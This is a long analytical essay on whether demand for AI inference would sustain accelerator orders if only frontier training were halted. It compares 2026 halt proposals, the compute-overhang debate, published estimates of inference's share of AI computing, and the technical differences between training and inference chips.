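# Would inference demand sustain AI chip orders if only frontier training stopped?

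## What would a training-only halt stop, and what would carry on?

A training-only halt stops AI training runs above a set threshold. Companies may still run their existing models, sell access to them, and carry out experiments and smaller training runs. A government could impose such a halt, or developers could agree on one among themselves, generally to let safety research and oversight catch up with what the models can do. If the permitted uses of AI chips kept the chip industry growing at its old rate, a developer that resumed training some years later could begin with a far larger run than the one it had given up. If they did not, chips would not be much better or cheaper than before the halt.

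These chips, called accelerators, are built for the arithmetic of neural networks. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known, while Google designs the TPU and Amazon the Trainium. A neural network's behaviour depends on its parameters, a very long list of numbers, and training adjusts them. In pre-training, the model predicts each next token (a word, a piece of a word or a similar unit) in an enormous body of text and code, and the training software slightly adjusts the parameters to make the right token more probable. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes afterwards, the model attempts tasks (each attempt is called a rollout), a grader scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

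Inference means running a trained model to produce output without changing its parameters. Serving is inference for outside users, paying or free. Developers also run a good deal of inference in-house, for example when their engineers use a model to write code. Rollouts, the outputs a model generates for use in training, are harder to classify. Generating them takes the same kind of chip work as answering a customer's question, but their purpose is training. Anyone who drafts a halt on "training" has to decide whether it covers generating rollouts or only the parameter updates that follow.

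Companies that offer AI products need accelerators to serve their users. Many rent them from hyperscalers or neoclouds. Hyperscalers, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, are the largest owners of data centres. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, mainly rent out accelerators and often borrow to buy them. Both order chips based on forecasts of customer demand. Their orders bring in revenue for Nvidia and the other chip designers, and that revenue, together with the prospect of more, funds research on the next generation of chips. Frontier training, meaning the largest runs by the leading developers, adds to demand for accelerators in the same way as serving users, because a developer planning a huge run needs them too.

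A halt would reduce chip orders in two ways. It would remove the reason to buy chips for the next large training run, and it would free the chips used for such runs, which could then do some of the inference that would otherwise have required new chips.

If a halt also restricted deployment, serving would shrink along with training, leaving little reason to order chips. Under a limit on chip production, rising demand for inference would not add to the stock of accelerators. A permanent ban could also reduce orders, because under a temporary halt a cloud company might keep buying chips partly in the hope that very large training runs would resume. The bill that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes as a permanent ban on "superintelligent" AI, might leave today's models in service but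 would remove that prospect.

### Where the proposals draw the line

The simplest rule would forbid any training run above a set amount of computation, say 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic multiplications and additions that make up training). Inspectors could check compliance by tracking where accelerators are and what they are doing. The research group AI Impacts notes in *Cruxes for overhang* that monitoring all runs above 10^26 FLOP is much easier than monitoring all runs above 10^20, and that monitoring at any fixed level gets harder as the world's total computing grows. Three American proposals from the second half of 2026 draw the line in other ways, and their differences considerably affect how many chips would stay in use.

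In August the AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts and policy proposals on advanced AI, proposed rules for how companies divide their computing in *How to pace the US frontier*. The simplest of its several options is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those a company keeps to itself. One way to enforce the pause is to require frontier companies to use 100% of their computing for inference for external customers. Any accelerator without a customer would have to stand idle. The group regards this as a stopgap until a more flexible rule is ready, such as a minimum of 70% for external inference and 25% for safety research whose code and results the company must publish. That rule would slow capabilities research rather than halt it, because it leaves 5% of computing for that work. The group's modelling also assumes that the safety research would advance capabilities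 as much as another 5% would.

OpenAI's chief scientist wants to draw the line at how well a model predicts. Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity. The calculation takes a body of text or code that the model has not seen in training. For each token, one records the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next, given everything before it. The average over N tokens,

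L = −(1/N) × Σ log p,

is the log-perplexity, also known as the cross-entropy loss, and lower is better. If the logarithm is the natural one, as is usual in this field, a score of 0.91 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among about 2.5 equally likely tokens, and 0.76 corresponds to about 2.1. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), those are roughly the scores of GPT-4 and of the OpenAI model that began to resolve open problems in mathematics. The test data came from OpenAI's own codebase, and Pachocki expects further large changes in ability between 0.70 and 0.68.

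He then proposed common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would agree not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached some concrete milestone. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that a framework for successive limits would follow the initial one. This amounts to a halt that ends when a condition is met instead of on a set date. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) relays a Reuters report that the proposal does not specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it, or who would verify it. A cloud company forecasting demand could not tell whether such a halt would last six months or six years.

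Eight days later Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, took up legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He calls a stop or pause to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but wants regulators to have the power to impose particular halts. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he prefers capability thresholds set by a qualified agency to a cap on computing, and would have the law block the training or deployment of models that pass those thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He gives no values for the thresholds. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the power would also cover commercial releases and a company's internal use of a model. Depending on how an agency used it, the result could be a training-only halt or a much broader one that also restricted serving.

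These designs treat reinforcement learning very differently. Under the 100% rule, a frontier company could not generate rollouts on its own accelerators, because a rollout has no external customer. It might instead pay an outside firm to run the model, grade the output and send the data back, and every token would then count as external inference. The AI Futures Project would close that loophole by having companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from others and not to train on customer data or saved inference logs. It concedes that companies might still stockpile data for later use, and that human engineers would keep making inference more efficient.

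A limit on perplexity alone would let reinforcement learning continue almost untouched. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, objects that the metric covers only pre-training and so misses at least half the picture. OpenAI's own chart supports him. GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier, although reasoning models had transformed what the products could do. A perplexity limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would probably have stopped GPT-4.5, a larger model, and let through nearly all of OpenAI's other progress up to late 2025. For chip demand, this exemption is large, since reinforcement learning rollouts and the updates that follow them also need accelerators. Pachocki mentions "other measurements" that might catch what perplexity misses, but until somebody specifies them, we can't know how much would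 remain exempt. Amodei's capability thresholds avoid this gap in principle, because they also apply to models that reach them through reinforcement learning.

The proposals also differ on internal use. Read strictly, the 100% rule would forbid a company's own engineers to run its models on its own accelerators. They could perhaps rent a rival's model, which the rival would count as external inference, but the AI Futures Project does not discuss this. Pachocki would limit the development of more capable models, and a developer could presumably keep using everything below the limit, though he also wants shared standards for testing new models before their first use. Amodei would regulate internal use directly. A company would have to assess the risks whenever it began to train a new frontier model or to use one in-house. If a model was much more capable than its predecessors, the company would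 have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help develop the next ones. Safety work would be exempt from the wait.

Much of AI companies' ordinary work is smaller than a frontier training run. It includes experiments, fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on narrower data), distillation (training a small model on the output of a larger one) and modest runs from scratch. A training-only halt as usually conceived would permit all of this because it falls below the threshold. The 100% rule would not permit it at frontier companies, but other companies could carry on. Pachocki's limit takes no account of size, so a small run would be allowed unless it produced a model that predicted too well. In a personal comment that thezvi reproduces, an employee of METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, called the metric a better basis for pacing than computing alone, because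 so much of the recent acceleration seems to come from getting more out of the same computing. A sufficiently efficient run could stay below a fixed FLOP threshold. Amodei would exempt smaller companies from the law, and UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research has continued at Anthropic while the company holds back pre-training of its next model.

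Any threshold based on capability needs a common measure, and there isn't one yet. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that the thresholds frontier companies have published differ substantially, which makes it hard for outsiders to verify whether a model has crossed one. Perplexity is also hard to compare, though less so, because developers split text into tokens differently and hold different test data. Microsoft could report a directly comparable score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model only because it uses OpenAI's tokens and had permission to use OpenAI's test set.

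Under the strictest of these designs, a frontier company could use its accelerators for almost nothing except serving external customers. A perplexity limit might rule out only the next big pre-training run. Whether inference would sustain chip orders is harder to answer in the strict case than in the lenient one, and people who disagree about the answer may have different halts in mind.

### The overhang argument

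Interest in the question comes largely from a long-running objection to pausing AI, which is that hardware would keep improving during the pause, so developers could leap ahead when it ended and make several years' progress in a very short time. Safety researchers would have had little chance to study the intermediate models, and everyone else little chance to get used to them. This stored-up potential is usually called compute overhang. AI Impacts defines an overhang as the room leading laboratories would have for a fast jump in capability, mainly through bigger training runs, if they chose to make one and no rule prevented it. It suggests measuring that room in orders of magnitude of training compute.

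Suppose the largest training run normally grows by a factor of g each year, and a cap holds it level for T years. If developers can catch up completely, the first run after the cap is g^T times as large as the last one before it. If growth merely resumes at its old rate, there is no jump, and the cap delays later increases in run size by T years. AI Impacts thinks the outcome would fall somewhere between these two cases but does not claim to know where.

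An overhang can build up in two ways, and inference demand affects both. First, accelerators may deliver more computing per dollar (better price-performance). If price-performance doubled every two years, to take a round figure, a developer with an unchanged budget could afford a training run four times as large after a four-year halt. Second, the world's stock of accelerators may grow as cloud companies buy them for serving, and those companies could switch some of them to training when the halt ends. Better price-performance depends on chipmakers continuing to pay for research, whereas a growing stock requires only that somebody keep buying existing chips. Inference demand could be enough to sustain one but not the other.

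Even with plenty of hardware, developers probably would not catch up fully after a halt. They learn from each training run how to do the next, and AI Impacts argues that a run of 10^28 FLOP would go better for a laboratory that had done one of 10^27 the year before. Progress also brings in revenue, investment and recruits, which speed further progress. A training-only halt would interrupt the learning from large runs but not the revenue from models already on sale, so it seems likely to leave a larger overhang than a halt that also shut down the products. If the limit on training then rose gradually, developers would have no opportunity for a sudden jump, and if it stayed in place and could not be evaded, the overhang would be irrelevant.

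The AI Futures Project has the same worry about what it calls "dry tinder", which is computing that an international agreement has kept away from capabilities research. If the agreement dissolved, that computing could enable a very fast takeoff. The project is less worried about a halt by the US alone, because it thinks one could last only about a year before China caught up.

Critics of the overhang argument dispute its premise that hardware would keep improving during a pause. Chips improve because companies invest in improving them, and companies invest because they expect sales. AI laboratories are among the most important customers, so a pause that removed their demand should slow hardware progress. The critics cite the shortage of accelerators during the boom as evidence that manufacturers plan cautiously. If chipmakers hesitated to expand when demand exceeded supply, they would presumably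 hesitate much more after their largest customers had cut back.

The land speed record offers a possible analogy for a training-only halt. Drivers made little progress on the 1939 record for more than two decades, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. In 1963 a jet-powered car took the record, and speeds rose very fast for the next two years. That looks like an overhang, and it happened because air forces and airlines paid for jet engines regardless of racing, which was never a noticeable part of the engine market. AI, by contrast, is a major market for GPUs and practically the whole market for TPUs. For the analogy to hold, inference demand would have to keep paying for chip development during the halt, as aviation did for jet engines.

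Defenders of the overhang argument think inference demand would sustain chip orders if only frontier training stopped. They find it implausible that a few laboratories training cutting-edge models account for all the demand for hardware. Video games created demand for GPUs before AI did, and people would want more inference from existing models even if nobody trained larger ones. On this view, a pause that covered only the largest runs would leave hardware and algorithms improving almost as fast as before, and most of the overhang problem would remain. They also suggest other explanations for the chip shortage. There may be physical limits on how fast anyone can build chip factories, or Nvidia may be selling fewer chips at a higher price because it has little competition.

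I think the games argument is a weak guide to the future, as it would be in any industry, because the customers who paid for the early products may not be able to pay for the next ones. The argument from inference is much stronger, though its strength depends partly on what causes the shortage. Suppose customers want D accelerators in a year, factories can make only S, and a halt removes F from demand. As long as D − F is at least S, every chip still sells and the halt only shortens the queue. If physical limits on production cause the shortage, then, chip output could withstand a fall in training demand of that size, though fewer bidders might mean lower prices and less money for research. Output is less secure if the shortage comes from cautious planning or from a dominant seller restricting supply, because sellers could respond to lower demand by making fewer chips.

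The defenders' case also weakens the longer a halt lasts. Existing orders and unmet demand might carry the industry through a short one. But the critics ask whether anybody's willingness to spend on chips would keep rising along a smooth exponential for ten years. That would depend on whether people kept finding new uses for models that were no longer getting much better.

The answer depends most on F, the share of the world's accelerators used for frontier training. If F is small, halting that training would leave most orders intact even if the critics are right about how chipmakers plan. If frontier training and inference each use half, inference would have to double before anyone needed new chips, except to replace those that wear out.

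## How much AI computing already goes to inference?

No public statistic gives the share of the world's accelerators used for frontier training. Companies and market analysts do publish figures for inference's share of AI computing. For 2026 alone, these range from about a quarter to about two-thirds, mostly because they differ in what they count and whose computing they include.

### Chip-hours, spending, servers and electricity

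Inference's share of chip-hours is the time accelerators spend on inference divided by all the time they spend working. This measure is the most relevant to a halt, because a halt would free chips. An hour on a new chip gets more done than an hour on an old one, so a careful count weights each chip by its performance. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, does this by converting chips to H100-equivalents. It divides each chip's rated 8-bit operations per second by the 1,979 trillion of Nvidia's H100. The result measures how much computing capacity a company has, but not how much the company uses it.

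Inference's share of spending is easier to check because it can come straight from company accounts, but it also depends on prices. If a company serves customers on old, cheap accelerators and trains on expensive new ones, inference will be a smaller share of its spending than of its chip-hours. Some analysts count what customers pay for inference rather than what it costs to provide, so the supplier's profit margin also affects the share.

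Shares of servers shipped describe one year's purchases, but companies run servers bought over several years. The analyst must also label each server as a training or inference machine before anyone uses it, and the owner can use it for something else.

Figures for shares of electricity usually compare gigawatts of capacity. Newer chips do more computing per watt, so these figures overstate how much of the computing older chips do.

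The four measures can differ a lot within a single fleet. Suppose a company has 1,000 H100s, all running inference, and 1,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200s, all training. Epoch AI's model assigns 1,453 watts to each H100 and 2,090 to each GB200, including their share of the surrounding equipment, and counts each GB200 as 2.53 H100-equivalents. Inference then takes half of the unweighted chip-hours, 41% of the electricity and 28% of the computing capacity. If the company bought all its GB200s this year and its H100s earlier, inference accounts for none of this year's shipments. Inference's share of spending depends on what the company paid for each chip.

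### Anthropic's prospectus

The firmest figures for any laboratory come from the prospectus Anthropic filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in October 2026, before its planned public share sale. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year. Hindustan Times, in *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*, describes this as the cost of the chips, data centres and power needed to train and run models.

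*Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, an article on the technology site Tom's Hardware, compares that total with the company's cost of revenue, which is roughly what Anthropic pays to run its Claude models for paying customers. The cost of revenue was $2.38 billion, or 27% of the total. In the first half of 2025, it was $1.02 billion out of $2.33 billion, or 44%. Tom's Hardware treats both percentages as upper limits, presumably because the cost of revenue can include expenses besides computing.

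The share fell even though Anthropic more than doubled its spending on serving these customers, because its spending on other computing grew much faster. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude cost at most $640 million. Including that, the share for all outside users was at most 34%, down from 49% a year earlier. The remaining spending, at least $5.93 billion, was nearly five times as much as a year earlier and covered training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude combined.

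Much of that remainder is also inference, because it includes rollouts and internal use. If these made up half of it, inference would take about two-thirds of Anthropic's computing. The same accounts would then put inference at 67% if computing were classified by what the chips were doing, or 27% if it were classified by who the output was for. Anthropic manages its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and, according to Tom's Hardware, does not disclose how it decides the split.

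Frontier training is also only part of the remainder. In a study of developers' research spending, Epoch AI found that the final training runs for released models account for a small fraction of computing for research and development (R&D). For the Chinese developer MiniMax, the median estimate was 12.2%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%, excluding the training of its Hailuo video models. Epoch AI describes that as similar to OpenAI's ratio. Experiments and unreleased models make up much of the rest, and a training-only halt would permit many of them. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether its ratio is similar, but a halt would probably free much less than two-thirds of its computing.

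The 27% is harder to interpret because compute was scarce. Anthropic told investors that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". In April, *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) reported that paying customers were running into usage limits and outages. The figure therefore reflects how Anthropic rationed its chips, and customers would have used more inference if it had been available. Anthropic buys most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. When demand exceeded that capacity, it could either take chips from research or rent more at short notice, which typically costs more per unit. Research spending rose nearly fivefold while customers were waiting, so the company evidently did not sacrifice much research to serve them.

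Short-term rentals cost more, which could also distort the comparison between spending and chip-hours. If Anthropic rented these chips mainly to serve customers, serving took a smaller share of its chip-hours than of its spending. More efficient serving would have lowered both shares. Revenue rose fourteenfold over the year while the cost of serving rose only 2.3-fold. That difference need not be due to scarcity alone or efficiency alone.

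### OpenAI's more even split

OpenAI has published no comparable accounts. Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), estimates from reported figures that OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, after using more for R&D than for inference in 2024.

OpenAI's spending figures suggest that computing is split roughly evenly between inference and R&D, with inference perhaps slightly behind. According to press reports collected by Epoch AI, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training, $1.8 billion on inference and $1 billion on research computing in 2024, with the cost of the research computing spread over several years. Inference was therefore 31% of the total. Epoch's newer documentation lists total cloud spending for that year as $6.8 billion, which would lower the share to 26%. For 2025 it lists $16.3 billion. An earlier Epoch AI analysis projected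 about $9 billion for R&D computing that year, which would leave about 45% for inference. In a separate study of whether AI companies can make a profit, Epoch AI assumed an inference share of 40%, covering both paying and free users.

These estimates depend on leaks and projections, so they are less reliable than Anthropic's filing. In one check, though, the leaks came fairly close. Press reports had put Anthropic's 2025 cloud spending at $6.8 billion, and the prospectus total quoted by thezvi is $7.3 billion.

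Over roughly the same period, OpenAI's inference share rose while Anthropic's fell, so AI labs do not all shift from training towards inference as they grow. Their strategies and customers differ. OpenAI serves around a billion people.

Epoch also counts the two companies' computing differently. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude on their own cloud platforms, and Anthropic pays for the computing this takes, which Epoch puts at about 10% of Anthropic's total. Microsoft has also run OpenAI's models for its own customers, but OpenAI did not pay for those chips, and Epoch leaves them out of its estimate. They might equal as much as 25% of OpenAI's own fleet. In that case, if OpenAI's fleet is 100 units and half of it runs inference, including Microsoft's 25 units would raise the inference share from 50% to 60% (75 units out of 125). If both companies were counted the same way,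 the difference between them might be larger than in the published figures.

### Computing outside the frontier laboratories

Even good figures for Anthropic and OpenAI would not show how most of the world's accelerators are used. Epoch AI estimated in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Some of these were not yet installed. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million were running, and if it takes two, about 12 million.

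Epoch concluded that the five developers with the most computing (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, and the frontier laboratories inside Google and Meta) probably had less than half of the world's operating capacity. Its more careful estimates from September support this, though not by a wide margin. The medians range from 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI to about 0.6 million for xAI, by then called SpaceXAI, and total about 6.1 million. That is 38% of the world's operating capacity if the capacity was 16 million, but 51% if it was 12 million. The estimates for individual laboratories are also very uncertain. For example, Google DeepMind might have had anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million.

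Epoch does not attempt a full account of who uses the rest. Google says about half of its machine-learning computing goes to its cloud business, which includes outside customers and companies that use Google's Gemini models. According to outside estimates for mid-2025, Meta divided its chips about evenly between frontier AI and recommender systems, which choose posts and advertisements. Other users of accelerators include smaller developers, businesses that run open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download), and people who build models for images, sound, biology or robots.

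This is how inference can lead worldwide while research leads inside a laboratory. Let s be the frontier laboratories' share of the world's AI computing, f the fraction of it that they use for inference, and r the corresponding fraction for everybody else. The world's inference share is then

I = s × f + (1 − s) × r.

If s is 40% and f is 40%, a value between Anthropic's and OpenAI's, then inference makes up most of the world's AI computing when r is above 57%. That seems plausible, because businesses running somebody else's open-weight model do no pre-training, and recommender systems run constantly for billions of people, though their owners also have to retrain them. Inference would reach two-thirds of the total only if r were about 84%, which is much less certain given how much training cloud customers, smaller developers and recommender teams do.

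The balance of AI computing could shift from inference toward research even if no company changed how it divided its own chips. OpenAI has been quadrupling its computing each year, while the world total has tripled. In an illustration Epoch calls naive, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's computing and keep growing a third faster than the total. They would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five. If frontier laboratories held 80% and still used 40% of it for inference, inference would make up at most 52% of the world's AI computing, even if everyone else used their chips only for inference. Chip orders would then depend much more on laboratories' research budgets, so a halt that restricted research would remove a larger share of demand than it would today.

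### Where the two-thirds figure comes from

The consulting firm Deloitte (2025) predicted in November 2025 that inference would take two-thirds of AI computing in 2026. The forecast appeared in the press release for its annual report on technology and media. In the report itself, Deloitte adds that the share was a third in 2023 and half in 2025. The forecast has been widely repeated, including by Business Today (2026) in March 2026, citing Deloitte.

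Deloitte cites its own analysis for the size of the chip market, but its endnote for the inference share cites only *Scaling AI without breaking the grid* (2025), a World Economic Forum article by Rodrigo Liang. Liang is the chief executive of SambaNova, which Deloitte lists among the makers of inference chips and which calls itself "the leading AI inference company" (SambaNova, 2026). He therefore has a commercial interest in the growth of inference, although that does not make the figure wrong.

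A more serious problem is that the article appeared on 3 January 2025, so anything in it about 2025 or 2026 is a forecast. Deloitte's wording makes the half share for 2025 look like an established fact and the two-thirds share for 2026 look like the next step in a measured trend.

Deloitte also does not specify whether "all compute" means chip-hours, operations or spending, and it is unclear how it counts reinforcement learning. It describes post-training, together with the long reasoning that models do before they answer, as a mix of training and inference. It also cites an Nvidia estimate that post-training as a whole takes 30 times as much computing as training the original model. If that is even roughly right, an analyst could turn a majority for training into a majority for inference by reclassifying post-training as inference. The two-thirds figure might be near the truth if reinforcement-learning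 rollouts count as inference, but there is very little evidence for it as an estimate of how much computing serves users.

### Why the forecasts disagree

According to *Inference Climbs to 71.7% of AI Platforms Infrastructure Spend by 2030* (2026), from the market-research firm Futurum Group, customers spent $23.1 billion on managed inference and $16.3 billion on managed training in 2025. In these services, the supplier manages the hardware and software. Inference made up 58.6% of this spending, up from 26.1% in 2022. It equaled spending on training in 2024, and Futurum expects its share to reach 71.7% in 2030.

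Futurum's market figures probably leave out most of what frontier laboratories do. OpenAI's cloud bill alone was $16.3 billion in 2025, as much as Futurum's estimate for the entire training market. The figures are a better guide to ordinary businesses, which mostly pay to use models that others have trained. Even in this market, Futurum expects spending on training to grow by 21% a year.

TrendForce, which tracks the electronics industry, forecast in *Aggressive Procurement of NVIDIA GB and Rubin Racks by North American CSPs* (2026) that the inference computing power of the five largest North American cloud companies would grow by about 122% in 2026, and their training power by more than 56%. Both figures describe the same Nvidia racks, so they don't show how the companies will divide their chips between inference and training. TrendForce rates the racks at 16 bits per number for training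 and 4 bits for inference. Chips calculate faster with fewer bits, and the inference figure grows more because Nvidia has improved 4-bit performance faster than 16-bit performance.

In the same release, TrendForce expects high-end training servers to make up about 55% of AI servers shipped in 2026, and inference servers to overtake them in the medium to long term. But Nvidia markets its flagship systems for both purposes, so many "training" servers will also be used for inference. The count also excludes general-purpose servers, though TrendForce (2026) reported in January that Google and Microsoft were about to buy more of them to handle inference.

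Two other forecasts measure AI computing by its power demand. McKinsey's *The future of AI workloads* puts worldwide demand in 2025 at 20.9 gigawatts (GW) for inference and 23.1 GW for training, which makes inference 47.5% of the total. For 2030 it forecasts 93.3 GW for inference and 62.2 GW for training, raising inference's share to 60%. McKinsey says inference will overtake training "by 2030", but if its growth rates of 35% a year for inference and 22% for training held steady, both would reach about 28.2 GW in 2026.

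ABI Research, in *Inside the Fast-Rising AI Inference Market* (2026), expects the crossover by 2033. It forecasts that inference will use 2 GW in 2026 and 46 GW in 2035, which is only half of McKinsey's figure for 2030. The 2 GW can hardly cover all inference, because OpenAI had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 and used about half of its computing for inference, which leaves only about 1 GW for everybody else. ABI's article deals mainly with companies that run generative models for businesses, and its forecast may cover a similarly narrow range of uses.

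McKinsey's total, however, looks high compared with Epoch's chip counts. In Epoch's model, a recent mix of Nvidia chips provides about 945 H100-equivalents per megawatt. At that rate, the 16 million H100-equivalents that may have been running at the end of 2025 would draw about 17 GW for training and inference together, compared with McKinsey's 44 GW. Cooling and less efficient older chips would account for some of the difference, and McKinsey may include capacity that was not yet in use. An error in the total would not necessarily distort the split, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on the 47.5% share.

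The evidence is consistent with inference using about half of the world's AI computing, but the share could be well above or below that. None of the figures below isolates frontier training.

| Measure | Scope | Date | Value for inference | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing spend, paying customers | Anthropic | First half of 2026 | At most 27% (44% a year earlier) | High for the dollar amounts, from the prospectus via Tom's Hardware; scarcity held serving down |
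| Computing spend, paying and free users | Anthropic | First half of 2026 | At most 34% (49% a year earlier) | Medium; free use is an estimate |
| Computing spend | OpenAI | 2024 | 26–31% | Medium to low; press reports collected by Epoch AI |
| Computing use | OpenAI | 2025 | About half | Medium; Epoch AI works from reported figures and leaves out Microsoft's own serving |
| "All compute", unit unspecified | World | 2026 | About two-thirds | Low; Deloitte relies on an article from January 2025 |
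| Spending on managed AI services | World | 2025 and 2030 | 58.6% and 71.7% | Medium for this market, low for all AI computing; Futurum Group |
| AI servers shipped | World | 2026 | About 45% not classed as high-end training servers | Low as a guide to use; TrendForce labels servers by type |
| Electricity demand | World | 2025 and 2030 | 47.5% and 60% of AI demand | Medium to low; McKinsey models demand, and its total looks high |
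| Electricity demand | World, probably a narrow set of uses | 2026 and 2033 | 2 GW in 2026; ahead of training by 2033 | Low; the starting figure from ABI Research is too small to cover all inference |

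## How do chips for inference differ from chips for training?

Most accelerators now in data centres can do both training and inference, so companies could switch them between the two when a halt began or ended. In 2026, however, Nvidia and Amazon introduced chips that generate text very quickly but are unsuited to training large models. If inference customers ordered mainly these chips, a developer planning a very large training run after the halt could use only part of the total stock.

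### A training step and an inference request

In each training step, the chips first run a large batch of text, often millions of tokens, through the model to get its predictions. This forward pass takes about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) per token for each of the model's weights, also called parameters. In the backward pass, which takes about four more, the chips calculate how to change each weight to improve the predictions. They then combine their results and update the weights. In *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, Patel and Singh (2026) use this total of about six operations per weight per token to estimate that training Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, on 15 trillion tokens took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations.

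Besides the weights, training chips must store the calculated changes to them, some running averages for the update, and intermediate results of the forward pass. Together these usually take several times as much memory as the weights alone. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, is less of a problem because the chip can use each weight it reads for thousands of tokens. The links between chips matter a great deal. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* (2026) explains that every GPU must share its results with every other before the next step can begin. These exchanges are large, so engineers designed training networks to carry a lot of data per second and worried less about latency, the delay before each message arrives.

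An inference request needs only forward passes, which come in two phases. In prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, running the model again for each one because every prediction depends on the tokens before it.

To make those predictions, the model uses a mechanism called attention, which relates each token to the earlier ones. Every layer of the model calculates two lists of numbers for each token, a key and a value, and later tokens need them again. The chip keeps them in memory so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. This store is the KV cache, and its size in bytes is

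2 × L × h × d × n × b,

where L is the number of layers, h the number of key-value heads (parallel sets of keys and values) in each layer, d the length of each list, n the number of tokens so far, and b the bytes per number. For Llama 3 70B with 16-bit numbers, Patel and Singh calculate a cache of 1.3 GB for a conversation of about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 GB for one of about 128,000. The weights take up 140 GB. OpenAI's older GPT-3 would need 618 GB for the longer conversation, far more than its 350 GB of weights, because each of its attention heads has its own keys and values. In Llama 3 70B, several heads share them.

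Large models don't fit on one chip, so decode, like training, needs fast links between chips. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, point out that the chips exchange small messages very often during decode. Latency therefore matters more than bandwidth, which is the reverse of training. Ma and Patterson both work at Google, which designs chips for both training and inference.

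### The roofline rule

A chip can't calculate with numbers that haven't yet arrived from memory. Engineers estimate how much this slows it down with the roofline rule:

R = min(P, B × I).

R is the attainable speed in operations per second, P is the chip's peak arithmetic speed, and B is its memory bandwidth in bytes per second. I is the arithmetic intensity of the task, the number of operations the chip performs for each byte it reads. If I is below P/B, memory bandwidth limits R and part of the chip's arithmetic capacity goes unused. If I is above P/B, the limit is P.

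That threshold has risen because chipmakers have increased arithmetic speed more than memory bandwidth. According to Ma and Patterson, the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs increased 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth increased only 17-fold. Most large accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. HBM's cost per gigabyte rose by about a third between 2023 and 2025.

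Nvidia's current flagship GPU, Rubin, shows how large the mismatch has become. Nvidia lists 288 GB of HBM, a bandwidth of 19.2 terabytes per second (TB/s), and 17.5 petaflops (quadrillion operations per second) of 8-bit arithmetic, so P/B is about 911 operations per byte. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* lists the bandwidth as 22 TB/s, which would make decode about 15% faster than in the calculations below.

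Suppose this GPU runs Llama 3 70B, an old model whose dimensions Meta published, with 8-bit weights that take up 70 GB. Reading all the weights once takes 70 GB ÷ 19.2 TB/s, or 3.65 milliseconds. At batch size 1, when the GPU serves a single user, it must do this for every token. The 2 × 70 billion = 140 billion operations per token would take only 0.008 milliseconds at peak speed. The intensity is 2 operations per byte, so the GPU reaches about 0.2% of its peak speed. The user gets at most 274 tokens per second, and reading the KV cache lowers this further.

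In prefill, by contrast, the GPU can use each weight for every token in the prompt before reading the next weight. With a 4,096-token prompt, this gives an intensity of roughly 8,000. The arithmetic takes at least 33 milliseconds and reading the weights still takes 3.65, so arithmetic is the limit. Writing 4,096 tokens for the same user would take the GPU about 15 seconds. Training works the same way as prefill, because the whole text is available from the start and the chip can process its tokens in parallel.

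Other models show a similar divide between decode and prefill, though its size varies. *FengHuang* (2025), a proposal for a new memory system, reports that decode in Qwen3 needs roughly 100 times as many bytes per operation as prefill. It also finds that prefill is becoming more limited by memory as models get sparser. A sparse model, usually a mixture of experts, sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. If each token goes to 8 of 256 experts, each expert receives one token in 32 on average. The batch then has to be 32 times as large for each expert's weights to be used on as many tokens as the weights in a model without experts. All the experts also have to stay in memory.

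### Total output or speed for each user

The GPU can use more of its arithmetic capacity by serving many users together. After reading a weight once, it can apply that weight to the next token of every conversation in the batch. With b users, it performs 2b operations per byte read, so about 456 users should be enough to keep the arithmetic units busy.

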